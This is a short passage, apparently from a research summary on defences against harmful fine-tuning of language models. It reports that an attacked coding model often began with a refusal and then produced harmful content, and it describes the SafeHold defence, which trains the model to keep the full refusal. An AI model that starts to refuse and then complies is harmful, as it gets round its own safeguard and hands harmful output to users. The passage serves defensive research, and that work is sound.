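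Defenses that protect refusals can also fail because a model can begin to refuse and then comply. Tian and colleagues examined 32 requests for which their attacked coding model was at least 90% likely to start its answer with a refusal. In 22 cases, it went on to write harmful content. A defense that makes only the first words safer would not prevent these failures in any harm category.

SafeHold trains the model to keep both its original first response and the rest of the refusal. It uses eight fixed safety examples that the company chooses before seeing the customer's data. Averaged over its developers' tests, SafeHold lowered the share of harmful answers by 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning. This suggests that a defense doesn't always need a large collection of safety examples covering every harm. But SafeHold, like Lisa and Antibody, works only when the company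 controls the training.
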